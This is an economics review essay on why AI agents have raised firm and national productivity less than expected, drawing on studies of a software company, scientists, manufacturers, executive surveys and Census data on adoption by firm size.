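Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the supply of code rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

However, Demirer and colleagues infer the 0.25 from the shrinking gains themselves, so it describes the pattern but doesn't prove that people cause it. Agents may write longer code for the same job, which would make the early rows of the table overstate the gains. Each release may also contain more new features than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. The data come mostly from public projects and leave out the software that companies write for their own use, where agents may do a lot of their work.

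Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users haven't found the good ones. A company can't solve either problem by reorganising its programmers.

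### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software emailed its engineers a twelve-month goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each of them completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

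Hardly anything changed when the email went out. Developers completed about 12% more work when they began using AI, and their output rose further as they used it more. Those who used it only lightly gained nothing. A comparison of each developer with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same month gives an estimate that AI multiplied output by at least 1.5. The company's total output rose by a factor of 2.09, but some of that increase reached all developers at once, and the data can't show how much of that part AI caused.

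The study provides evidence against the bottleneck account at the stage of code review. Pull requests across the company more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. If human review had been a fixed limit, the changes would have piled up. Instead, the company relieved the bottleneck in less than a year, largely by giving reviews to AI, the same technology that had caused it. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise.

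That is not the last stage, though. Demirer and colleagues also found a large rise in pull requests, but most of the gain disappeared at later stages, so the two studies are compatible. The study by He and colleagues could not measure what the extra changes were worth to customers. Counting reversals also misses slower damage, such as code that fails a year later when nobody at the company understands it. The company was also an easy case because it was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending. Its bill for Claude Code alone rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

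After adopting AI, developers completed about 44% more pull requests in code repositories that the company had created since 2022. In older repositories, some of which dated back to 2012, the increase was about 12% and could have been chance. Bresnahan and Greenstein found that organisations with complex applications had similar trouble replacing their mainframes. The agents could read the old code but still helped less with it, which weakens Amodei's argument that reading a company's code can make up for a lack of experience there. The newer repositories also use more modern programming tools, so the age of the code may not be the whole reason for the difference.

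He and colleagues checked whether developers who used AI pulled further ahead of those who did not after each of three Anthropic model releases. The gap didn't widen, which might suggest that practice mattered more than better models. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, too few for a reliable comparison, and a new model could also have helped both groups through the AI reviewers.

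### When the next stage is a laboratory

A company can't hand the next stage to AI as easily when that stage is a physical experiment. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of 637 American and British scientists with records of how people use Google's Gemini. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

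These are the scientists' own impressions, and online panels may have attracted unusually frequent users of AI. Most of the scientists did not report a growing backlog. But the bottleneck account predicts this pattern. Checking AI's output also uses up some of the time saved. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

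How much work it takes to check a result depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system to know whether it works. James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford, told Hall that so far robots can mainly run some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Researchers interviewed for Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also face the problem of validating a coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

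Little of this delay comes from scientists' habits or their institutions. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that discovery still depends on tasks AI may not yet do well, which is a technical limit. But a laboratory can remove some of the delay by reorganising, much as factories did for electric motors. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes a start-up, Capable, that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental results in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The others include equipment for making the compounds quickly and testing them in cells and mice.

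### Unbroken chains of tasks

If every handover between an agent and a person takes time, the productivity gain from the agent depends on which tasks it can do as well as how many. Johnston and colleagues cite *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a theory paper by Demirer and four co-authors, which finds that AI raises productivity most when it can do an unbroken chain of tasks.

Paying a supplier is a simple example. A clerk reads the invoice (step 1), matches it to the order (2), checks the price (3), confirms that the goods arrived (4), assigns the cost to a budget (5) and schedules the payment (6). Each step takes the clerk ten minutes. An agent does its steps almost instantly, but the clerk spends eight minutes briefing it and checking the result for each handover, however many steps it does in a row.

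| Steps the agent does | Clerk's own steps | Briefing and checking | Clerk's total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 min | 0 min | 60 min |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 30 min | 24 min | 54 min |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 30 min | 8 min | 38 min |
| All except 4 | 10 min | 16 min | 26 min |
| All six | 0 min | 8 min | 8 min |

An agent that does three scattered steps saves the clerk six minutes, while one that does three consecutive steps saves 22. Doing only step 4 would save two minutes, but adding step 4 when the agent already does the other five saves 18. A firm might therefore see almost no benefit from several improvements in a row, then a large benefit from the next.

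A better agent might close the gap at step 4 by phoning the warehouse to ask about the delivery. Or the warehouse could start recording deliveries in a system the agent can read, and then even today's agent could do all six steps. Better models and reorganisation can substitute for each other, which is one reason the dispute is so hard to settle with data on use. The software company in He and colleagues' study chose reorganisation when it let AI review and approve some of the changes that AI had written.

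The example favours agents in one respect, because errors build up over a long chain. The clerk may need longer to check six steps than one, unless there is a quick test of the final result. Programmers often have such a test because they can run the code, which may be part of why agents spread through software first.

### Which obstacles better models will remove

A firm has to give an agent permission to use its systems and supply the knowledge its staff carry in their heads. It also has to arrange for someone to review the agent's work and decide who answers for mistakes. Patel's argument that firms would hire capable agents as readily as they hire people depends on these complements being easy to provide.

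*AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes a dinner of human-resources executives in late 2026, at which one said they had inherited a $10 million AI bill that nobody could justify. Others thought they might have to redesign entire workflows. Brian Elliott, who works at a workplace consultancy, said that individuals report gains their companies can't see in their results, and that AI has made it faster to write code but not to work out what to do with it. Consultants earn money from companies that believe they need to change, so their accounts aren't neutral, but they match what Demirer and colleagues found.

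In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic attributes part of the problem to "the natural resistance to change within organizations". This explanation may be too simple. Bresnahan and Greenstein rejected a similar one for the slow move away from mainframes, which they attributed to the difficulty of co-invention. AT&T's slow automation also had little to do with staff resistance.

Written-down knowledge looks likely to be the first of the four complements to become easier to produce. Codex users can save instructions for a recurring job as a "skill" that others in their organisation can reuse. Some skills come with the product, while others record things like a team's writing standards. The share of weekly Codex users who used any skill rose from 5.4% at the start of March 2026 to 26.6% in mid-June. The growth came largely from add-ons and from skills that users or their organisations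 had written themselves, so people can evidently write down some local knowledge within months.

Expertise will probably remain valuable for longer, because somebody has to know what to ask for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made most of those about how to do it. The agent did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. A model that planned better would need less guidance, but it couldn't decide a company's goals.

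Review is partly a technical problem. People check an agent's work because it makes mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, people can check less of the work, and AI can do some of the checking. That has already happened at one software company. It will take much longer where the work has to be tested on mice or on a building site. Jobs like writing a contract fall in between, because no quick test exists and a person has to read the result.

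Permissions involve both kinds of problem. Connecting an agent to a firm's systems should keep getting cheaper, but someone still has to decide whether the agent may see the payroll or send money, and that decision depends on how well it resists attack. Peck reports that security fears are keeping some companies from making major changes. Models that were harder to trick would ease those fears more than reorganising the company would.

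Better models would help least with accountability. Banks worry that they may have to pay if an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. According to Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, companies that think they might be liable are "just stopping the activity". Fewer errors would make that risk cheaper to insure, but banks, their customers and the courts would still have to decide who pays for the remaining errors.

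## Whether productivity falls before it rises

If firms have to reorganise around agents, the J-curve model predicts that they will look less productive for a while and then more productive. The most thorough test of this prediction for any kind of AI comes from American factories using AI that predates ChatGPT.

### American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys that asked manufacturers how they used AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped devise the J-curve model, is one of the four researchers. One dataset covers about 28,500 factories in 2021. The other covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms, with results for 2012 and 2017 and growth figures up to 2021. The AI recognises or predicts things, for instance by spotting faulty parts on camera or forecasting when a machine will break down. About 23% of factories used some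 AI by 2021.

Factories that use more AI produce more, but they are also bigger and better equipped. After the researchers accounted for size, industry, other software, management and capital, factories whose AI use was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between a factory and the average) had 1.33% lower total factor productivity.

Factories that choose AI may still differ in ways the survey missed. The researchers therefore looked for an instrument, meaning something that leads some factories to use more AI but has no other effect on their productivity. The survey had asked managers what prevented or delayed their use of AI, and about 12% named a lack of AI expertise. Factories that did not report this problem used slightly more AI, by 0.083 of a standard deviation, and their value added per worker was about 6% lower. If AI caused the whole difference, a full standard deviation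 must do about twelve times as much damage. In logarithms, which let percentage changes add up, the calculation is

effect of AI = difference in productivity / difference in AI use = −0.064 / 0.083 = −0.77

That is a fall of about 54% in value added per worker. After allowing for capital, total factor productivity falls by 44%.

McElheran and colleagues don't regard 44% as typical. It applies to factories that adopted AI only because they did not lack the skills. These factories make up about 3% of the sample and tend to keep less of their information in digital form. The method also multiplies any error by twelve. A manager who has never considered AI has no reason to report lacking the skills for it, and may run a less productive factory for other reasons. If such managers lowered the productivity of the group reporting no skills problem by 1%, the estimated loss would be about 12 points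 too large on the logarithmic scale.

One check supports the method. In single-factory firms and in workshops that make small custom batches, the answer about skills predicted neither AI use nor productivity, as expected if it is linked to productivity only through AI use. This makes a productivity loss more believable, but not a loss of 44%.

The second dataset is probably a better guide to the usual size of the drop. It compares each firm in 2017 with the same firm in 2012, which removes the effect of lasting differences between firms. The researchers assume that practically no manufacturer used AI in 2012. By 2017, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% lower productivity.

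Some of that loss was real, whereas the dip in the J-curve model is mainly an accounting error. In the 2021 data, AI caused factories to accumulate half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people. However, other factories in the same firm seem to have become more productive, so the firm's overall loss can be smaller than one factory's loss suggests.

Among firms that survived, those that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in revenue per worker. By 2021, the average firm had therefore made up less than a fifth of the earlier 2% loss, though this comparison is rough because the two productivity measures differ. McElheran and colleagues also warn that their growth estimates are probably too favourable and are less reliable than their estimates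 of the early losses.

### Why older firms lost more

The loss depended heavily on a firm's age. The table shows what the study's estimates imply for one standard deviation more AI.

| Age of firm | Productivity, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in revenue per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | none |

On these estimates, firms younger than about 13 years gained from the start, with no dip. Fifty-year-old firms dipped and showed no recovery by 2021. Only firms between these ages followed anything like a J-curve, and theirs was incomplete.

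Older factories depend more on routines their workers have built up over the years. McElheran and colleagues give the example of a car plant where workers wrote production problems on whiteboards so that managers could fix them for everyone who did the same job. At factories more than 25 years old, AI made such practices less common. Fewer ordinary workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets.

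The researchers attribute roughly half of the older factories' loss to this decline, by comparing a 32% loss with a total loss of 68%. But percentage losses compound, so the share is closer to a third on a logarithmic scale. Both figures depend on the same skills question as the 44%, so they are just as uncertain.

Firms trying to enter new markets lost less than firms that competed on low costs, perhaps because they could spread the cost of the new system over growing sales. McElheran adds in MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* that firms that had already digitised their work had a much easier time, because their old data could help predict what would happen next.

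It is uncertain how much of this applies to agents, because the study's AI predated the large language models that agents run on, and many of its costs came from changing physical production. A law firm that subscribes to an agent doesn't need robots or a stock of half-finished goods, and it can cancel. Manufacturing is also where firms use agents least. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 3% of respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey were expanding the use of agents in manufacturing, compared with 12% in IT.

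The factory results therefore can't show how deep or long a dip from agents would be. But agents might also cause firms to lose useful routines. Suppose an insurer's claims staff stop their weekly meeting about odd cases because an agent now flags those cases. The meeting may also have been how new staff learned the job and how managers noticed new kinds of fraud. If so, the insurer would save a few hours at once, but only notice much later that new staff were learning less and managers were missing fraud.

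### What executives report

Surveys from the past year cover the AI that firms use now, but they rely on executives' beliefs about its effects. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of the executives said it had not changed sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment. On average, the executives estimated that AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over those three years.

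The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year. American executives expected 2.3% over the three years, and German and Australian executives expected 0.9%. Overall, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7%, whereas American employees who were asked the same questions in a separate survey expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

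These averages are less precise than they look. Executives chose among no effect, an effect below 5% and an effect above 5%, and the researchers counted the last two as 2.5% and 7.5%. If the typical small gain were 1% and the typical large one 6%, the expected 1.4% would shrink to just under 1%. Yotzov and colleagues show that executives' forecasts of their own firms' sales and employment have been accurate a year ahead. But executives have been forecasting sales for years, and they have very little experience predicting the effects of AI.

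Baslandze and colleagues surveyed 734 American financial executives in late 2025 and found that most firms were spending little on AI. The median firm with at least 500 employees planned to spend $300,000 in 2026, or about $260 per employee, and the median smaller firm planned to spend $12,500, or about $360 per employee. Most of the money went to subscriptions, services and training.

The survey measured productivity in two ways. Executives estimated how much AI had raised output per worker, and they separately estimated its effects on revenue and employment. Subtracting the employment effect from the revenue effect gives an implied change in revenue per worker. If AI raises a firm's revenue by 1% and cuts its staff by 0.5%, revenue per worker rises by about 1.5%.

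When asked directly, executives put the productivity gain for 2025 at about 2.1% in large firms and 1.7% in small ones. But their answers on revenue and employment implied an average gain of only about 0.6%, rising to an expected 1.8% in 2026.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay, as in the J-curve. Firms improve their work first, while staff are experimenting and learning, and the revenue comes later. They point out that the gains executives perceived in 2025 are close to those implied by the same executives' forecasts for 2026, but this shows only that executives expect revenue to catch up. Executives may instead be overestimating how much AI helps, or AI may save time that employees don't use to produce anything customers will pay for.

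Both surveys found a slightly positive average effect, not a dip. This is weak evidence against the J-curve, because the model predicts a dip only in firms that invest heavily in reorganising. Firms that spend about $300 per employee on AI have probably not moved a tenth of their staff to redesigning their work. Executives might also fail to connect AI with losses it caused indirectly, such as a month of delays while a department changed its procedures.

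A later survey gives no sign that the payoff has spread. McKinsey collected 1,719 responses in May and June 2026, and 37% of respondents said AI had had some effect on their organisation's operating profit, the same share as a year earlier (ITPro, *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises*). Meanwhile, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of respondents from large organisations who said they were expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40%. The J-curve would predict growing use of agents without a rise in the share reporting an effect on profit, but wasted spending could produce the same pattern. The 37% figure also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so firms that already benefited may have gained more.

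### Companies that hire AI specialists

Larger gains appear among companies that build their own AI systems. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measured a firm's investment in AI by how many workers with AI skills it employed, from specialists in older machine learning to people who work on agents. They found that firms that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not in the previous decade.

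Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, reports that among American companies listed on the stock market, those whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more saw sales per worker grow by an extra 6.2 percentage points between 2018 and 2024, and total factor productivity by an extra 7.5 points. That is about one extra point a year. Acquisitions, offshoring, the pandemic and earlier productivity trends do not explain the result.

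Babina and colleagues trace the gain to organisation capital, a form of intangible capital that consists of lasting knowledge of how to run a particular firm. For example, if an AI specialist builds a system that records how the firm's best engineers diagnose faults, the firm can keep using it after those engineers leave. They classify 58% of AI jobs as building such capital, compared with 31% of other jobs. Babina adds in *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the gains build up over several years and are especially large in firms that started with little organisation capital.

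This fits the later part of the J-curve, since firms invested for years before productivity rose. But there is no sign of an earlier fall, because AI investment made no measurable difference to productivity in the previous decade. Early costs and gains may have cancelled out, or both may have been small.

The results are weak evidence about an ordinary firm that rents an agent. Listed companies are mostly large, and those that hire many AI specialists may have had other advantages. The extra point a year is also measured relative to other listed firms, so some of it may be business taken from competitors, which would add nothing to national productivity.

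The factory study and this one seem to conflict, because the first found losses and the second found gains over overlapping periods. Differences in what they measured could explain much of this. McElheran and colleagues measured AI use in manufacturing firms, most of them unlisted, while Babina and colleagues counted the AI specialists employed by listed firms of all kinds. Babina argues in a 2026 review that datasets on AI can lead to different conclusions because they capture different things, such as invention or use.

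| Study | Firms and technology | Was there a fall? | Was there a rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues | American manufacturers, industrial AI, 2012–2021 | Yes, about 2% within firms | Yes, but much smaller, and only among survivors |
| Babina and colleagues | Listed American companies with AI specialists | No | Yes, about one point a year from 2018 to 2024 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries, all kinds of AI | No | Barely, 0.29% over three years |
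| Baslandze and colleagues | American firms, all kinds of AI | No | Yes, about 0.6% in 2025 |

None of these studies has data on the same firms through a fall and then a rise in productivity with agents. McElheran and colleagues followed the same firms through both, but with older AI. Babina and colleagues studied a period before the main agents for programmers came out in 2025, and the two surveys were about AI in general.

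### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson claimed that a "harvest phase" had begun. He based this on an estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. As Ma reports, he was responding to new official figures that revised the number of jobs added in 2025 down from 584,000 to 181,000. The economy had kept growing at a healthy rate, so if fewer people than first estimated had produced that output, each must have produced more.

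The missing 403,000 jobs are about a quarter of 1% of American payrolls, so the revision can explain only about a quarter of a percentage point of productivity growth. The rest of Brynjolfsson's estimate depends on how fast output grew, and statisticians revise output figures too. The first estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2026 was an annual rate of 3.6% (Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026)). A month later the estimate was 4.9%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026), mainly because the estimate of economic growth had risen from 3.4% to 4.3%.

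Growth over a full year is steadier. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first put growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1%, a figure since revised to 2.4%. The second quarter's annual rate was 2.1%, so the two quarters before it must have averaged only about 1.3%. Much of the year's growth therefore came from one very good quarter. Brynjolfsson himself said it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend.

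Productivity can also rise for reasons unrelated to technology. If firms hire too many people in a boom and then let some go without losing sales, output per worker goes up. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics thinks this explains the earlier job cuts in information and communication technology, where companies had overhired during the pandemic. But Ma reports that the cuts continued while the industry was booming, which Brown took as evidence that AI was making a large contribution.

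The timing also makes it hard to credit AI with all of the recent rise in productivity growth. Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* reports that American output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. The faster growth began months before the release of ChatGPT, when investment in AI was still small. More people had been changing jobs and starting businesses as the country came out of the pandemic, which could explain why growth picked up. AI may have helped to sustain it since.

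Data centres complicate the figures further. The J-curve model concerns investment that statisticians miss, but they count a new data centre as output. If building one adds more value per hour of work than the rest of the economy does, national productivity rises even if nobody has yet used the AI inside it. Baslandze and colleagues cite research finding that AI-related investment added at least as much to economic growth in 2025 as information technology did during the dot-com boom. A few large technology companies did most of the investing, so their construction could raise the national figures while most other firms saw little change. Data centre construction can't be the whole explanation, because growth was already faster in 2022, before the largest projects.

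If firms' use of AI had caused the acceleration, productivity should have picked up most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson compared industries and found that it did, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, because it uses little AI but its productivity improved a lot. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong. Syverson warns against dropping retail, because with so few industries, leaving out an inconvenient one can produce almost any result.

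The surveys of executives allow a rough check on how much AI could have contributed. Growing at 2.2% a year instead of 1.5% adds about 2.1% to productivity over three years. American executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had raised their firms' productivity by less than 0.3% in that time, about an eighth of the extra growth. Baslandze and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.6% in 2025 alone, which would account for most of one year's extra growth as Syverson measures it, but less than half of the increase Brynjolfsson saw. AI has probably contributed something, but estimates of how much differ severalfold.

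The latest annual productivity growth of 2.4% is close to the average since mid-2022, so it doesn't show the take-off that Brynjolfsson described. It doesn't rule out a dip either, because productivity might have grown faster if firms had not been spending time reorganising.

National productivity figures may never show a clear J-curve, because firms start to reorganise at different times. Gains at firms that began in 2025 could hide losses at firms that begin in 2027.

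## Why large firms lead and whether others catch up

Much of the cost of adopting agents is the same for large and small firms. For example, lawyers have to read the supplier's contract once, whether ten people or ten thousand will use the agent. A large firm can spread that cost over more workers. David's threshold model, which explained why farmers with more wheat bought reapers first, therefore predicts that large firms will adopt agents first.

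Let F be the one-off cost of legal review, security and redesign. Let v be the yearly benefit per worker after paying for subscriptions, and T the number of years the benefit lasts. A firm with n workers gains nvT in total, so it should adopt if n is larger than

n* = F / (vT)

If F is $500,000 and each worker yields $2,000 a year for three years, only firms with more than about 83 workers adopt.

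| Fixed cost | Yearly benefit per worker | Years it lasts | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $2,000 | 3 | 83 workers |
| $100,000 | $2,000 | 3 | 17 workers |
| $500,000 | $10,000 | 3 | 17 workers |
| $500,000 | $2,000 | 1 | 250 workers |

Making an agent five times as valuable per worker lowers the threshold as much as cutting the fixed cost by four-fifths. If a new model makes the redesign obsolete after a year, the threshold triples.

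Few American firms have more than 83 workers, but they employ most workers. Allen reports that firms with at least 100 employees make up 2.4% of all firms and provide about 66% of jobs. Lowering the threshold from 83 workers to 17 would therefore add many firms, but at most another third of the workforce.

### What agents could do to the fixed cost

Agents can do some parts of this work better than others. Suppose the $500,000 consists of $250,000 for redesign, $150,000 for security and $100,000 for legal review. Agents that wrote the connecting software and the missing manuals might cut the redesign to $50,000, which would lower the threshold to 50 workers. Even if the redesign were free, the threshold would be about 42. Lowering it to 17 would also require cheaper security and legal reviews.

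Suppliers could do work such as security audits and contracts once for many customers. A software company that sells an agent to 1,000 dental practices can pay for one security audit and write one standard contract. If that costs $500,000, each practice's share is $500, which the gains from one worker's use of the agent would cover in three months. Bresnahan and Greenstein found that off-the-shelf software did little for large organisations with complex systems, but dental practices resemble one another much more than insurers do. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* reports that falling costs have already made AI more accessible to small firms.

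A firm also has to find out what an agent is good for. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field experiment on firms and warns that having access to AI is different from knowing where to use it. A large firm can pay someone to look for uses, while the owner of a small one has to look in their spare time.

### What the Census supplement found

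*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about AI that the Census Bureau added to its business survey from November 2025 to February 2026. Of the roughly 1.2 million businesses sampled, about 117,000 (10%) responded. A low response rate can bias a survey, but interest in AI probably had little effect on who answered, because the AI questions were part of a general survey of business conditions.

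Under the Bureau's new, broader wording, 18% of firms had used AI in at least one business function. These firms employed 32% of workers, which implies that the average firm using AI had a little over twice as many workers as the average firm not using it.

Firm size therefore matters much less than in the worked example. With a strict threshold of 83 workers, fewer than 5% of firms would use AI, and they would employ about 70% of workers. In fact, many small firms use it, and most large firms say they don't.

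AI use also varies by industry, partly because the benefit per worker does. If AI yields $2,000 a year per worker at an advertising agency and $100 at a building firm, the agency needs about 83 workers to recover a $500,000 cost in three years, and the building firm needs about 1,667. Bonney and colleagues found that 50 to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI. In the Census Bureau's figures for early May 2026, the rate was 39.7% for information firms of all sizes and about 14% for retailers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which looks at what firms pay for, concludes that industry matters much more than size. In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) found that firms' most common reason for not using AI was that it did not apply to their business.

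The other reason is that the survey counts chatbots, which need much less setup than agents, so firm size may matter more for agents than these figures suggest.

Most firms that had adopted AI used it in only a few business functions: 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 listed in the supplement. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production, sourcing and distribution were among the least common. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms had adopted it for a business function, so some employees were using AI before their employer had formally adopted it.

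### Rates by size since then

Willison's chart of the Census data gives more recent rates for seven firm sizes. Each rate is an average of six surveys, up to 4 October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms use AI slightly more than those with five to nineteen employees. The differences are small, but Bonney and colleagues found a similar J-shaped pattern in the supplement. A plausible explanation is that the fixed cost depends on firm size. The owner of a three-person design studio can decide to use AI and start the same afternoon, because the studio has no legal department or approval procedure. A firm of fifteen may already need an agreed policy on customer data, but has few workers to spread the cost over. Age may matter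 too, since Yotzov and colleagues found higher use at younger firms, which are often small.

Asking firms only whether they use AI also makes large firms look further ahead than they are. Allen points out that a firm with more employees is more likely to have at least one who uses it. If each worker had a 1% chance of using AI, independently of the others, about 3% of three-person firms would have a user, compared with 92% of 250-person firms, even though the average share of workers using AI would be the same in both groups.

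The gap in AI use between large and small firms is not obviously closing. According to the Census Bureau, use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. By May, 37% of the largest firms and under 20% of the smallest used AI. That gap of at least 17 percentage points is close to the one in Willison's October averages, which was about 17 points. So although AI use has started growing again among the smallest firms, they have not gained much ground. The 2026 rates don't fit the claim in the SBA Office of Advocacy's *AI in Business* that small firms had recently closed the gap.

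Over a longer period, small firms do seem to have gained. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a 2018 survey of 850,000 firms. Fewer than 6% of them used any of five AI technologies, such as machine vision, but most very large firms used at least one. The definitions differ too much for an exact comparison. But companies often had to build those older systems themselves, whereas anyone can rent a chatbot, and in the threshold model small firms gain most when the fixed cost falls.

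### Which large companies adopt

Large firms may also lead because of things that tend to accompany size, such as better management or earlier investment. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examined this in *How Organizations Use AI* by linking OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, to the accounts of American public companies. The median adopter had 2,934 employees in 2024 and spent $113 million on research and development, while the median non-adopter had 424 employees and spent $10 million.

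They then measured what each company had built up by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Companies were more likely to adopt AI if they had spent more per employee on research and on overheads, which include management, marketing and training, as we would expect if AI needs intangible capital beside it. But the estimate for overheads halved and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded technology and other research-intensive industries. The records also leave out companies that use another supplier's AI. The "small" companies in the data have hundreds of employees, so we can't use the study to explain why a ten-person firm waits.

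About half of the recent growth in output tokens came from organisations that already had the product. From June 2025 to March 2026, total output tokens rose sevenfold, while tokens from organisations that had adopted by June 2025 rose about fourfold. For every 100 tokens produced at the start, these earlier adopters added about 300 and newcomers added about another 300.

Use accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers. If practice were the main cause, organisations' use should have accelerated at different dates, depending on when they started. A more likely cause is something that reached all of them at once, such as a better product. This supports Patel's view that capability limits use, at least for existing customers. However, most of the growth came from ChatGPT rather than the Codex agent.

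Larger companies were more likely to adopt, but they used the product less per employee. A large company can adopt by buying accounts for one department, so it may count as an adopter even though thousands of its employees never use AI.

Deep use is rare even among the largest companies. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, had a language model score the annual reports of America's leading listed companies on a five-point scale. In 2025 only 11% had made AI a core part of their business, and about two-thirds of those were technology companies. Companies with more employees scored higher within the technology sector but not outside it. Some technology companies may have scored well because they sell AI, which is weak evidence of how they run their own offices. Still, size alone does not lead to deep use, since otherwise far more than 11% of these companies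 should have made AI a core part of their business.

### Heavy users and typical users

In January 2026, the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's corporate customers used 2.6 times as many tokens per user as its typical corporate customers. By June, the ratio had grown to 8.3. It also varied by industry, and in June it was 11.7 in information and technology and 5.3 in manufacturing.

OpenAI concludes that the leading firms are "pulling away", but it ranks firms afresh each month, so the leaders in June may not be the leaders in January. If a different set of firms runs a huge project each month, the top tenth will always look far ahead even though no firm stays in it. However, 19% of active users at the heavy-using firms used skills (saved instructions for recurring jobs), compared with 3% at typical firms, which suggests a lasting difference in how the firms work.

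OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of value. Suppose two insurers each settle 1,000 claims, but one uses eight times as many tokens because its agent rereads the whole file at every step. The extra tokens haven't produced any extra output. Chatterji and colleagues found that heavy users among ChatGPT Enterprise customers tended to have higher revenue per employee. But after accounting for size, industry and other characteristics, they found no meaningful link between revenue per employee and tokens per employee.

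Spending is a somewhat better measure, because a firm that pays a large bill every month presumably expects something in return. Ramp, an American corporate card and bill payment company, tracks AI spending by more than 70,000 of its customers. The first column below comes from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, published in mid-2026. The October figures come from a Taiwanese news report, 方 (2026), *美企前1%大戶月砸萬美元！每名員工AI支出暴增三倍*.

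| AI spending per employee per month | Mid-2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of firms | $7,449 | $10,199 | 37% |
| Top 10% of firms | $611 | $801 | 31% |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 | 43% |

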